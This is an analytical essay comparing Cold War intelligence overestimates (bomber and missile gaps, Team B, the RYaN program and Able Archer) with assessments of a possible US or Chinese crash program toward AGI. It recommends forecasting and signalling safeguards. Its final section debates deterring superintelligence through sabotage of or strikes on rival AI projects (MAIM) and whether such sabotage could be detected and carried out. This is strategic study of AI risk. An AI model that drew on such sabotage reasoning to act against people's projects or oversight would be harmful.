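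The essay also says that all the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no military links. It warns that each country could come to believe the other is ahead, and that their labs' secrecy would make the mistake harder to correct. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a general willingness among Americans to treat AI development as wartime mobilization. A Chinese analyst who reads such language every day could easily overestimate the probability of an American crash program before looking at any evidence about command or chips.

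An order under the Defense Production Act that gave one training project first claim on several companies' chips would most change the judgment.

### When private labs do the racing

The hardest case for this approach is a government that gets most of what a crash program would deliver by letting private labs race. American companies already spend a far larger share of the economy on AI than the government spent on Apollo. They also try several methods at once, as General Groves did, and their investors pay for the failures. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints.

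If a private American lab built AGI, Washington could demand access to the finished system within days. Analysts in Beijing might therefore write, "We think Washington is unlikely to be running a crash program, but we think an American company could build AGI without one, and we would probably learn of it late."

Relying on competing labs has drawbacks for the government. The labs keep their methods from one another and use many of their chips to serve customers. They can also sell their best models abroad or turn down military work. No single lab can train a model as large as the country's combined compute would allow.

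It is hard to tell whether Washington has chosen this arrangement as a strategy, because leaving companies alone looks much the same either way. The difference would be easier to see if investors lost patience and the labs began to cut their largest training runs. If Washington let the labs shrink, it probably never had a strategy that depended on them. If it covered their losses on condition that they kept training larger models, or suspended competition law so that they could share methods, the labs would be moving toward a crash program even though their owners had not changed.

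Beijing would find it harder to rely on a private race. According to Brookings, export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones on compute. Many Americans in the field believe the decisive step will be automating AI research itself, which China is not close to doing, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. If Chinese leaders came to share that belief, waiting for their companies to catch up would look less attractive, and American analysts should raise their starting probability for a Chinese crash program.

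## Bomber gaps, missile gaps and inflated estimates

Twice in the 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have several times as many long-range weapons as it ended up building. Politicians and journalists turned the forecasts into public scares about a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" that supposedly left the United States behind. The agencies were right that the Soviet programs existed but overestimated how many weapons they would produce. An analyst who correctly identifies China's chips and labs could likewise overestimate what China will do with them.

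### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet Union showed its new Bison, a jet bomber that looked comparable to the American B-52, at an air display in Moscow. The Soviets apparently flew the same ten aircraft past the reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some bombers are normally under repair, 20 in the air implied up to 40 in service, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. The ten were probably the only Bisons in existence.

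Analysts inferred a crash effort, and their forecasts rose steeply.

| Year of estimate | Soviet heavy bombers forecast |
|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100 jets by mid-1959 |
| 1956 | About 800 by mid-1960 |
| 1957 | 400–600 in 1960, including tankers |
| 1958 | 100–200 in 1960, including tankers |

Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet military estimates at the CIA, writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviet Union never had more than 150 intercontinental bombers, plus about 50 that it used as tankers.

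In March 1956 the analysts warned that their evidence was sometimes fragmentary and that they had also relied on judgments about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that Moscow would want to destroy American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft, and would therefore build many long-range bombers. Each step was plausible, but Soviet leaders chose to wait for missiles instead of building a large bomber force.

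The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, flew over the Soviet Union five times in June and July 1956. Its photographs disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, according to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. But the forecast of 800 heavy bombers, issued that August, stood for more than a year.

By May 1957 the CIA's estimates board believed that Soviet units had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, both new heavy bombers. The 1956 estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by the middle of 1957. In CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), the board admitted that this cast doubt on the forecast of 800 heavy bombers, but advised against publishing a correction before the next annual estimate. That estimate, published in November, still forecast 400 to 600. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*,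 by the president's son, records the much larger cut a year later.

### The missile gap

Until 1957 the agencies expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In December the agencies wrote that the missile program had extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. They forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

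Soviet boasts made the forecasts seem more credible. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. A CIA paper presented the claim as fact that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the agency's internal history.

That August a panel of outside experts found good evidence against a crash program. It had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests since the previous November, but there had been only 15. The panel judged the pace "deliberate" but still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

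In February 1960 the agencies also rejected the idea of a crash program, but Parkinson and Potter show that their figures for missiles on launchers were still far too high:

| Date | Actual | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* reports that all the agencies considered a figure above 200 by mid-1961 unlikely. Their agreement made the range look more reliable than it was.

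In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet missile sites and confirmed only the test range. U-2 flights had not covered much of the country, which could explain why analysts had not seen the sites, but it was harder to explain why there was so little sign of the work needed to build them. CIA analysts thought that a force of 500 missiles could require up to 500,000 construction workers, as well as many factories. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

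In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2, which ended the flights. The first Corona satellite to return usable photographs of the Soviet Union flew in August, and by the following summer analysts had identified two missile complexes in photographs from its successors. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows. The Air Force still believed there were about 50.

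The first Soviet missiles were huge and used fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long, so Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. Analysts saw continued testing and assumed that mass deployment would follow.

### Why the forecasts were too high

Analysts often treated what the Soviets could build as what they would build. The February 1960 estimate based its low missile figures on the output of one factory and its high figures on the output of two. When officials tried to forecast Soviet intentions instead, senators at a January 1960 hearing demanded to know why the CIA had changed the "yardstick". The defense secretary in 1959 had said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

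The armed services also had money at stake. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. In August 1960 the agencies' forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700, and the estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. Parkinson and Potter write that these footnotes served the services' short-term interests. But many officers probably believed their own figures, and the Army and Navy's low forecasts were the closest to the truth even though they suited those services.

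Garthoff explains that estimators feared an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. An analyst who thinks this way may raise a forecast without any new evidence, and the next official may raise it again for the same reason. By the time the forecast reaches a president, nobody can tell how much of it was added out of caution.

The estimates then became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Three of the senators who criticized the administration's missile policy, John Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and Stuart Symington, sought the Democratic nomination. Press reports credited the Soviets with hundreds of operational missiles, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, and Kennedy blamed President Eisenhower for the gap. Eisenhower could not easily answer without revealing secret sources. Kennedy learned as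 president in 1961 that the gap was a myth, as CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* notes.

### Too low, then Team B

Underestimates were common too. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 came years before analysts expected it. In 1964 the agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but the true number was 1,371. Even the Air Force had forecast only 600 to 900. Analysts assumed Moscow would stop building once it had enough missiles to deter an attack, although the United States had not stopped at that point.

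US intelligence analysts underestimated Soviet weapons aimed at Europe and Asia while overestimating those aimed at America. In early 1960 they expected about 250 medium-range missile launchers, but the Soviets eventually had 709. Routinely cutting every alarming forecast would have made these underestimates worse.

The low forecasts of the 1960s led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private advisers, to complain that the estimates were too complacent. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let three outside "B Teams" examine the same secret data and write competing assessments. Two covered technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, covered Soviet objectives.

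The technical teams did useful work, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Pipes's team was less successful because its members all came from one side of the debate, which made its conclusion predictable. Details also leaked to the press.

The team on Soviet objectives made several large errors, all of which overstated the threat. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It described a relentless military buildup just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of military spending. It had no evidence that the Soviets were developing a new way to detect submarines without using sound, but treated the lack of evidence as ominous.

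The team had little direct effect on the official estimates. Garthoff thinks it encouraged the Air Force and made some of the CIA's statements more equivocal but no better.

Two senators defended the Team B exercise. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that a team set up to find out why forecasts had been too low should consist of people who had thought they were too low. In 1962, he wrote, a similar team might have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to judge which side was right, which he said it had to do to assess the quality of an estimate. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still endorses many of Team B's criticisms, including that analysts looked at each Soviet weapon in isolation.

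Moynihan's argument supports using a team picked for its one-sided skepticism to find weaknesses in an old estimate, but that team should not also write the new one. The committee recommended panels with a range of views and closer supervision. For a review of China's AI program, that would mean including both people who expect a crash program and people who doubt there will be one, and asking them all to forecast the same things.

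### Claims about an AI gap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, called for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare". According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission had written that the two countries were "neck and neck" and that the leader varied by technology. That judgment covered a whole group of technologies. For example, the commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) finds that China leads at every stage of the battery supply chain.

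China's success with batteries shows that its industrial policy can work, but it is not evidence of a race to AGI. China's capable AI labs and the state funding for them in 2024 showed what China could do, as the missile factories had for the Soviet Union. To support the claim of a race, the commission would have needed evidence of a decision, such as an order or a deadline.

Two months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model, which roughly matched o1, a model OpenAI had previewed the previous September. Within a week, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a single day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because after Sputnik American analysts moved their forecast for the first Soviet missiles from 1960–61 to 1958–59, and the original forecast turned out to be more accurate.

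Much of the panic concerned DeepSeek's costs. The company had reported that training V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million. It calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said clearly that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it as the full cost of catching up with America.

The head of Scale AI exaggerated in a different direction when he said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought only around 10,000 were H100s and many were weaker models.

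Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. He competed with DeepSeek and wanted stricter chip controls, but his estimate was specific enough to check. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Later that year, The Cipher Brief cited similar estimates of three to seven months for open models.

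These figures are good evidence against the claim that China has overtaken the United States with its public models. They also suggest that it is close enough for analysts to take seriously. But they leave out a good deal:

- Unreleased models. When R1 appeared, OpenAI had already announced results for o3, a stronger model that the public could not yet use. Chinese labs may also have better models than they release.
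- The size of the lead in ability. Suppose the best American model gains 12 points a year on some test and the best Chinese one is 7 points behind. The lag is seven months. If American progress doubled to 24 points a year and the Chinese model stayed 7 points behind, the lag would fall to three and a half months, although China had not closed the gap in ability.
- How a lab reached its score. A developer that trains on a rival's answers may do well on tests but struggle to advance without a rival to copy.
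- The number of copies each country can run. A government with ten times as many chips could get far more research done with an equally good model.

Nor can they reveal whether the state is directing the work.

### Who benefits

Many American companies benefit when China seems close to catching up. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", while asking for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. That November Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted permission to sell China more chips, said it was "nanoseconds behind". One member of the 2024 commission, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon. Chinese labs also have reason to claim parity, because it impresses investors and officials.

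Officials who run export controls benefit when China looks far behind, because they can present a large American lead as proof that the controls work. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he warned against taking too much comfort from that number. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000. Neither figure is a confirmed count, but if Epoch AI is right, the official forecast was too low by a factor of four.

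Beijing may play down its progress to avoid tighter controls, and people who want AI companies to slow down have a reason to deny that there is a race. Eisenhower, who wanted to limit military spending, had a similar reason to deny the missile gap, and he was right that there wasn't one. A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false.

How people handle evidence is a more useful sign. Someone who is honestly alarmed should be willing to give a number and a date, show the data and say what would change the forecast. In early 1960 the Air Force had a long list of suspected missile sites that it had not shared with the agencies' joint missile committee, and the committee's chairman had to ask for it in writing. Withholding the list was a bad sign even before anyone knew how many missiles there were.

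Another test of a forecast is whether it changes when expected evidence fails to appear. The CIA's estimates in 1960 were also far too high, but its analysts worked out what a large program should look like, admitted that they could not find it, and cut their figures when satellite photographs arrived. If an analyst expects China to gather 500,000 chips at one site by a certain date and they don't appear, the analyst should lower the forecast. Saying only that the program must be well hidden would repeat Team B's mistake about submarines.

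### Practical safeguards

Governments should publish a range for each important forecast, even when they keep the evidence secret. In 1960 voters heard leaked fragments and politicians' versions of them. A published range would have been wrong that year too, but it would have given newspapers the low figures as well as the high ones. Governments should also publish corrections as soon as analysts agree on them, without waiting for an annual report as the CIA's board did in 1957.

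Someone should then score the forecasts. For a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time, one standard method takes the width of the range and adds 20 points for every unit by which the truth falls outside it. A low score is better. The agencies did not attach a probability to their range of 140 to 200 missiles for mid-1961, but if it had been a 90 percent range, the score would have been:

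60 + 20 × (140 − 4) = 2,780

An analyst who admitted knowing very little and gave a range of 0 to 200 would have scored 200. In June 1961, the Army and Navy wrote that the Soviets had "a few" missiles, which was correct but too vague to score.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may be hard to score, because there may be no agreed date for its arrival. Analysts can still forecast the number of chips Huawei will make next year, the largest cluster that any Chinese lab will control, or the lag between the two countries' best public models. An office whose forecasts of all three have been too high for several years should say so when it next estimates the chance of a crash program.

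A dissent should also include a number, a reason and the evidence that would settle the dispute. Wallop complained that the estimates had confined dissent to "little footnotes". The 1960 estimate had the opposite problem, because a president could find support for almost any policy among its 36 footnotes. Two or three clearly explained alternatives alongside the main forecast would be easier to use.

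People whose budgets depend on an estimate should supply evidence but not set the final figure. In January 1960 Khrushchev said that the Soviet armed forces had about 3.6 million members, while the American estimate was 4.3 million. Each US service estimated the size of its Soviet counterpart, and their new figures added up to even more than the earlier estimate. The CIA asked the services to justify their numbers in detail, and in many cases they could not. The agencies eventually accepted that Khrushchev's figure was roughly correct.

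Like the military services, American AI labs know a lot about the rival's technology, in this case Chinese models, but also want government contracts and favorable rules. Their test results would be valuable to an estimator, but the estimator should not work for them. The Pentagon office that would house Harrigan's proposed monitoring cell promotes the military's own use of AI and could gain if the Chinese threat appeared larger. It would be better to put the cell in an intelligence agency that has no AI program to fund.

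## How watching each other's programs can speed them up

A government that overestimates a rival's AGI program can help push the rival into a crash program, even if neither side wants a race. If Washington wrongly concludes that Beijing has started a crash program and pools American labs' chips in response, Chinese analysts will see the pooling and may advise their leaders to do the same.

### The security dilemma

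Political scientists call this a security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds in kind. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American scholar Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on two conditions.

One condition Jervis considered is whether attack has the advantage over defense. When it does, a state can't safely wait for proof of its neighbor's plans. European general staffs in 1914 believed that attacking quickly would win the war, so one army's mobilization pushed the next to mobilize. The other condition is whether defensive steps look different from offensive ones. A country that builds border fortresses instead of tanks protects itself without threatening its neighbors, and they can see that. Jervis thought the situation was doubly dangerous when attack had the advantage and nobody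 could tell defensive steps from offensive ones.

Nobody knows yet whether AI favors attack or defense. A model that finds flaws in software helps both hackers and the companies trying to repair the flaws. For AGI, how much a state would gain by building it first matters more. If the first state could use AGI to speed up its own research and stay ahead for good, each side would have reason to rush even on weak evidence that the other was rushing. A state that could catch up within a year would have less reason to rush and could wait for better evidence.

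Jervis's other condition is more clearly a problem, because chips, power stations and secure labs look much the same whatever their purpose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. To an analyst in Beijing, a lead kept for defense would look the same as a bid for dominance. A few steps are easier to recognize as defensive. For example, a government that fixes the software in its hospitals and power stations and publishes the fixes makes itself safer without threatening its rival.

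### What RYaN's officers counted

The Soviet Union's RYaN program is an example of how watching a rival can feed fear. Named from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack, it used a list of indicators to detect Western preparations for a surprise strike. The KGB started and led the program in 1981 under Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader the next year. Many Soviet commanders remembered the German invasion of 1941, which had caught Stalin unprepared.

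In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Miles uses an East German document from November 1984 to describe four groups of signs. Each sign could also have a harmless cause.

| Group | Signs to look for | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Political and military | Unusually full government parking lots; several former presidents arriving in Washington | A budget crisis; a funeral |
| Intelligence | Tighter travel limits on Warsaw Pact diplomats | A spy scandal |
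| Civil defense | Large blood drives; museums closing to move their artifacts | A natural disaster; building repairs |
| Economic | Large transfers to Swiss banks; mass slaughter of livestock | A market panic; cattle disease |

In October 1981, three former presidents did gather at the White House, on their way to Anwar Sadat's funeral in Egypt. The KGB also told its London officers to watch the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid.

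KGB specialists fed such observations into a computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. PFIAB, the presidential advisory board that had prompted the Team B exercise, later said the model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that it might need to attack first. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the model's estimate of Soviet power was 45 percent of American power by 1984. Its designers considered 60 percent safe and 40 percent critical.

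The model measured relative strength, which is poor evidence of intent. An index of AI chips would have the same weakness.

The reporting system made matters worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that foreign posts had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. His colleagues ignored the requests until they realized that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 they sent reports that he later thought might have fed the alarm, according to *Editorial Note*, an appendix to the official history of US foreign policy reproduced by the National Security Archive. Headquarters had asked for these signs and could mistake them for independent confirmation.

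### How close the danger came in 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which commanders practiced releasing nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Around the same time, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. One squadron asked to leave its jamming equipment off its planes because of an unexpected weight problem, so American analysts suspected it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

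Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, advised against a matching alert because there was too little evidence to justify one. A month later he read in a fuller report that the Soviet alert had included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons. In 1989 he wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

US intelligence agencies stated firmly in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. Perroots's complaints led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to reexamine the evidence. In February 1990, after more than 75 interviews, the board called those estimates overconfident and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". It also criticized the agencies' assessments for not leading Washington to reconsider which of its own actions might look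 like preparations for war.

Miles argues that there was no near miss. The Politburo discussed mostly domestic matters at its next two meetings. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes. He also doubts that RYaN could have driven leaders toward war, because the KGB still treated it as a research project. The KGB had sent instructions to some posts only that February, and the list of 292 items was not final until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered RYaN a waste of time.

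The National Security Archive (2018), however, published a speech by Andropov and Politburo-level warnings about NATO's autumn exercises, and concluded that senior Soviet figures feared a first strike to varying degrees. Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, sides with Miles and warns against using American files alone to judge what Soviet leaders believed. But Miles's evidence is also incomplete, because the KGB's main archives remain closed and he relies partly on East German and Czechoslovak files.

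The dates of Able Archer affect whether it could have caused the Soviet alert, which had begun by the evening of 2 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) rejects the claim that the exercise ran from 2 to 11 November, and Miles dates it from 7 to 11 November. If Miles's dates are right, nothing that happened during the exercise could have caused the alert, although earlier exercises or preparatory messages might have.

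The alert was real, and Gordievsky didn't know about it, so it is separate evidence from his account of RYaN. But nobody has shown that one caused the other. The more cautious conclusion is that RYaN increased anxiety inside the KGB, but the claim that it nearly started a war is unproven. It is also uncertain whether RYaN sped up Soviet arming. Jones and colleagues report that Moscow increased military procurement by 5 to 10 percent in 1983. CIA analysts later suggested that Andropov might have encouraged fear of the West to win the military's support.

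### A feedback loop for AI

A similar loop could begin with an attempt to stop theft:

1. An American lab finds spies, so it screens its staff, isolates its networks and publishes less.
2. Chinese analysts record new secrecy and raise their estimate of an American crash program.
3. As a precaution, Beijing moves chips from several companies to one secure site.
4. American analysts record consolidation, which their list rates as strong evidence of a crash program.
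5. Washington pools its own labs' chips and adds more secrecy, and Chinese analysts record that too.

Every observation in this loop is accurate, but the watcher mistakenly ignores its own part in causing what it observes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American analysts give a Chinese crash program a 5 percent chance. They believe there is a 60 percent chance that Beijing would pool its chips if it had a program and a 10 percent chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, so seeing the pooling raises their estimate to 24 percent.

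But if new American secrecy had made Beijing 40 percent likely to pool its chips even without a crash program, the ratio would be only 1.5, and the estimate would rise to 7 percent. Analysts can't make this correction unless they know what their own government and labs have been doing, and some of that may be secret from them.

The public record of 2025 and 2026 contains parts of this loop.

| Step | What followed | Evidence of a causal link |
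|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate the next day | Very weak; they had planned Stargate earlier |
| Anthropic developed Mythos | Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it | Fairly strong; officials said they feared the model |
| Washington barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Beijing discussed limiting foreign access to its own models in July | Mostly timing; China had already tightened other rules |
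| Washington adopted the name "Super Intelligence" | A Chinese writer described AI as a new American strategic project | Direct, but it shows one writer's opinion and no change in policy |
| Washington restricted rented chips on 16 November 2026 | Beijing threatened countermeasures | Stated by China's commerce ministry, but about trade |

The Mythos case comes closest to showing one country speeding up because of what it saw in the other. Even there, Chinese companies had commercial reasons to build a similar model. American companies and officials regularly cite Chinese progress as a reason to go faster, but the companies were already racing one another. No public evidence shows either government pooling its labs' chips because the other had become more secretive, so the most dangerous part of the loop remains a hypothesis.

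### When watching reassures

Surveillance can also calm fears, as it did when satellites showed there was no missile gap. In March 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told a small audience that satellite photographs had shown that American guesses about Soviet missiles were badly wrong, and that the United States had been building things it didn't need. In 1972 the first agreements limiting strategic missiles barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring satellites or deliberately hiding missiles from them.

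Good sources also reassured Moscow in 1983, and they provided much better evidence than full parking lots. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the communications system NATO would have used to order a nuclear strike and believed they would recognize a real order.

Evidence that a rival is weaker than feared doesn't always slow a program down. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the missile gap proved to be a myth. AI programs are also harder to check than missile programs, because satellite images can show how many silos a country has but not what a data center's chips are used for.

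### What each government says it agreed to in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At their September meeting in Washington, Xi called for keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said both leaders accepted the term "super intelligence". The United States called the related talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported.

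The accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ more. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting. Washington had not yet published its own summary when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

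The American version therefore comes mainly from remarks to the press. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November but gave no details or timetable, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should be involved in any military decision made by AI, then described the agreement more narrowly as covering major military operations. Xi's reported words were about human control in general. Part of this wasn't new, since Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

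These statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of restraint, and Bessent said the military agreement would not affect competition for AI supremacy. Regular meetings, a named official on each side and a limit that outsiders could check would be much stronger evidence.

### Lowering the risk

Analysts should list signs of restraint alongside signs of danger. Every RYaN sign described above counted toward war, so an uneventful month could never make Moscow feel safer. An AI list could include items such as these, with thresholds adjusted for each country:

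| Group | Sign of restraint over one year | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Rival labs hire at least 20 senior researchers from one another | Hard |
| Secrecy | Eight of the ten leading labs publish details of their training methods | Medium |
| Chips | No state-directed user receives more than a tenth of the country's new AI chips | Hard |
| Money | State investors fund at least three competing labs on commercial terms | Medium |
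| Rhetoric | The AI dialogue meets at least twice and publishes agreed minutes | Easy |

Analysts also need to record their own side's actions in the same chronology as the rival's. If Beijing pools its chips three weeks after Washington announces new clearance rules, the minister should see both dates. Someone with access to secret American programs should check the record, because the analysts may not know about those programs.

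Headquarters should ask for negative findings as well as alarming ones, and let people in the field say how much they trust each report. Staff at a station that finds nothing for a year shouldn't have to fear that their superiors will think they're lazy.

Governments could also explain in advance the steps that a rival is most likely to misread. In 1983 American planners kept Reagan and other senior leaders out of Able Archer to make clear that it was only an exercise. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm required 42 days' notice of large military exercises in Europe. Washington could tell Beijing that several labs were about to tighten security against theft and would continue releasing models. If the releases then stopped, Chinese analysts would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

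Officials could use the new channel to ask about a strange observation before acting on it. The answer might be a lie, and the question could reveal what the asker's satellites or spies can see. Officials should therefore agree beforehand on a few questions based only on public evidence, such as why a lab canceled its cloud contracts or where its missing chips went.

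## What warning would have to show before sabotage or a strike

Asking a rival about a strange observation does little harm if the analysts turn out to be wrong. Some strategists expect governments to sabotage a rival's AI project, or even bomb it, before it succeeds. A warning that a crash program exists would not justify either step unless leaders also knew how close the program was to something dangerous, where it was running, and whether an attack would stop it.

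The best-known version of the idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a form of deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper is mainly about superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

They expect great powers to threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone plans it, and they want governments to make those threats more orderly, with agreed limits, inspections and small steps before large ones.

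### Four premises

MAIM works only if each side can detect a rival's bid for dominance, disable it, make the threat to do so believable, and act in time.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja think the first condition is realistic because intelligence agencies would readily spy on a rival's labs, and most labs are poorly protected. Jason Ross Arnold disagrees in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that chips and data centers are unreliable guides to progress because a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Arnold also imagines that Washington could see chips meant for a nationwide cloud service and mistake them for a surge toward superintelligence.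 That mistake is plausible because China is building a national computing network.

A government that leaves its labs open to reassure a rival may help the rival catch up, because a spy who can find out how far a lab has got can probably also steal some of its work.

On the second condition, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground. Disruption can range from covert interference to open attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, because developers can restart from an earlier copy of the model. The essay also cites a small, informal sample of two tabletop exercises, in which the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged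 each other's projects but both kept making progress.

An open attack would be more destructive but harder to carry out. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If a program were split among ordinary data centers, an attacker would have to hit many more sites, most of which also serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that AI-assisted inspection will help once development is less centralized, but Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet.

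The third condition is that the threat must change the rival's behavior. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope for the best. Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote this objection, reply that the threat would still force the rival to spend time and money on protection. They add that if the rival hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, other states would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions.

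The first part of that reply is reasonable, but the second could cause a serious error. Labs also harden their sites against thieves. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry so that nobody can hope to cripple it, while promising not to attack China's. An analyst in Beijing who applied Hendrycks and Khoja's rule could mistake this defensive policy for a bid for dominance, especially if Washington had refused to allow inspections.

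People disagree most about the fourth condition, time. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. MIRI's essay says the change could plausibly come too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will instead arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so analysts might have years of warning but never see a clear moment to act.

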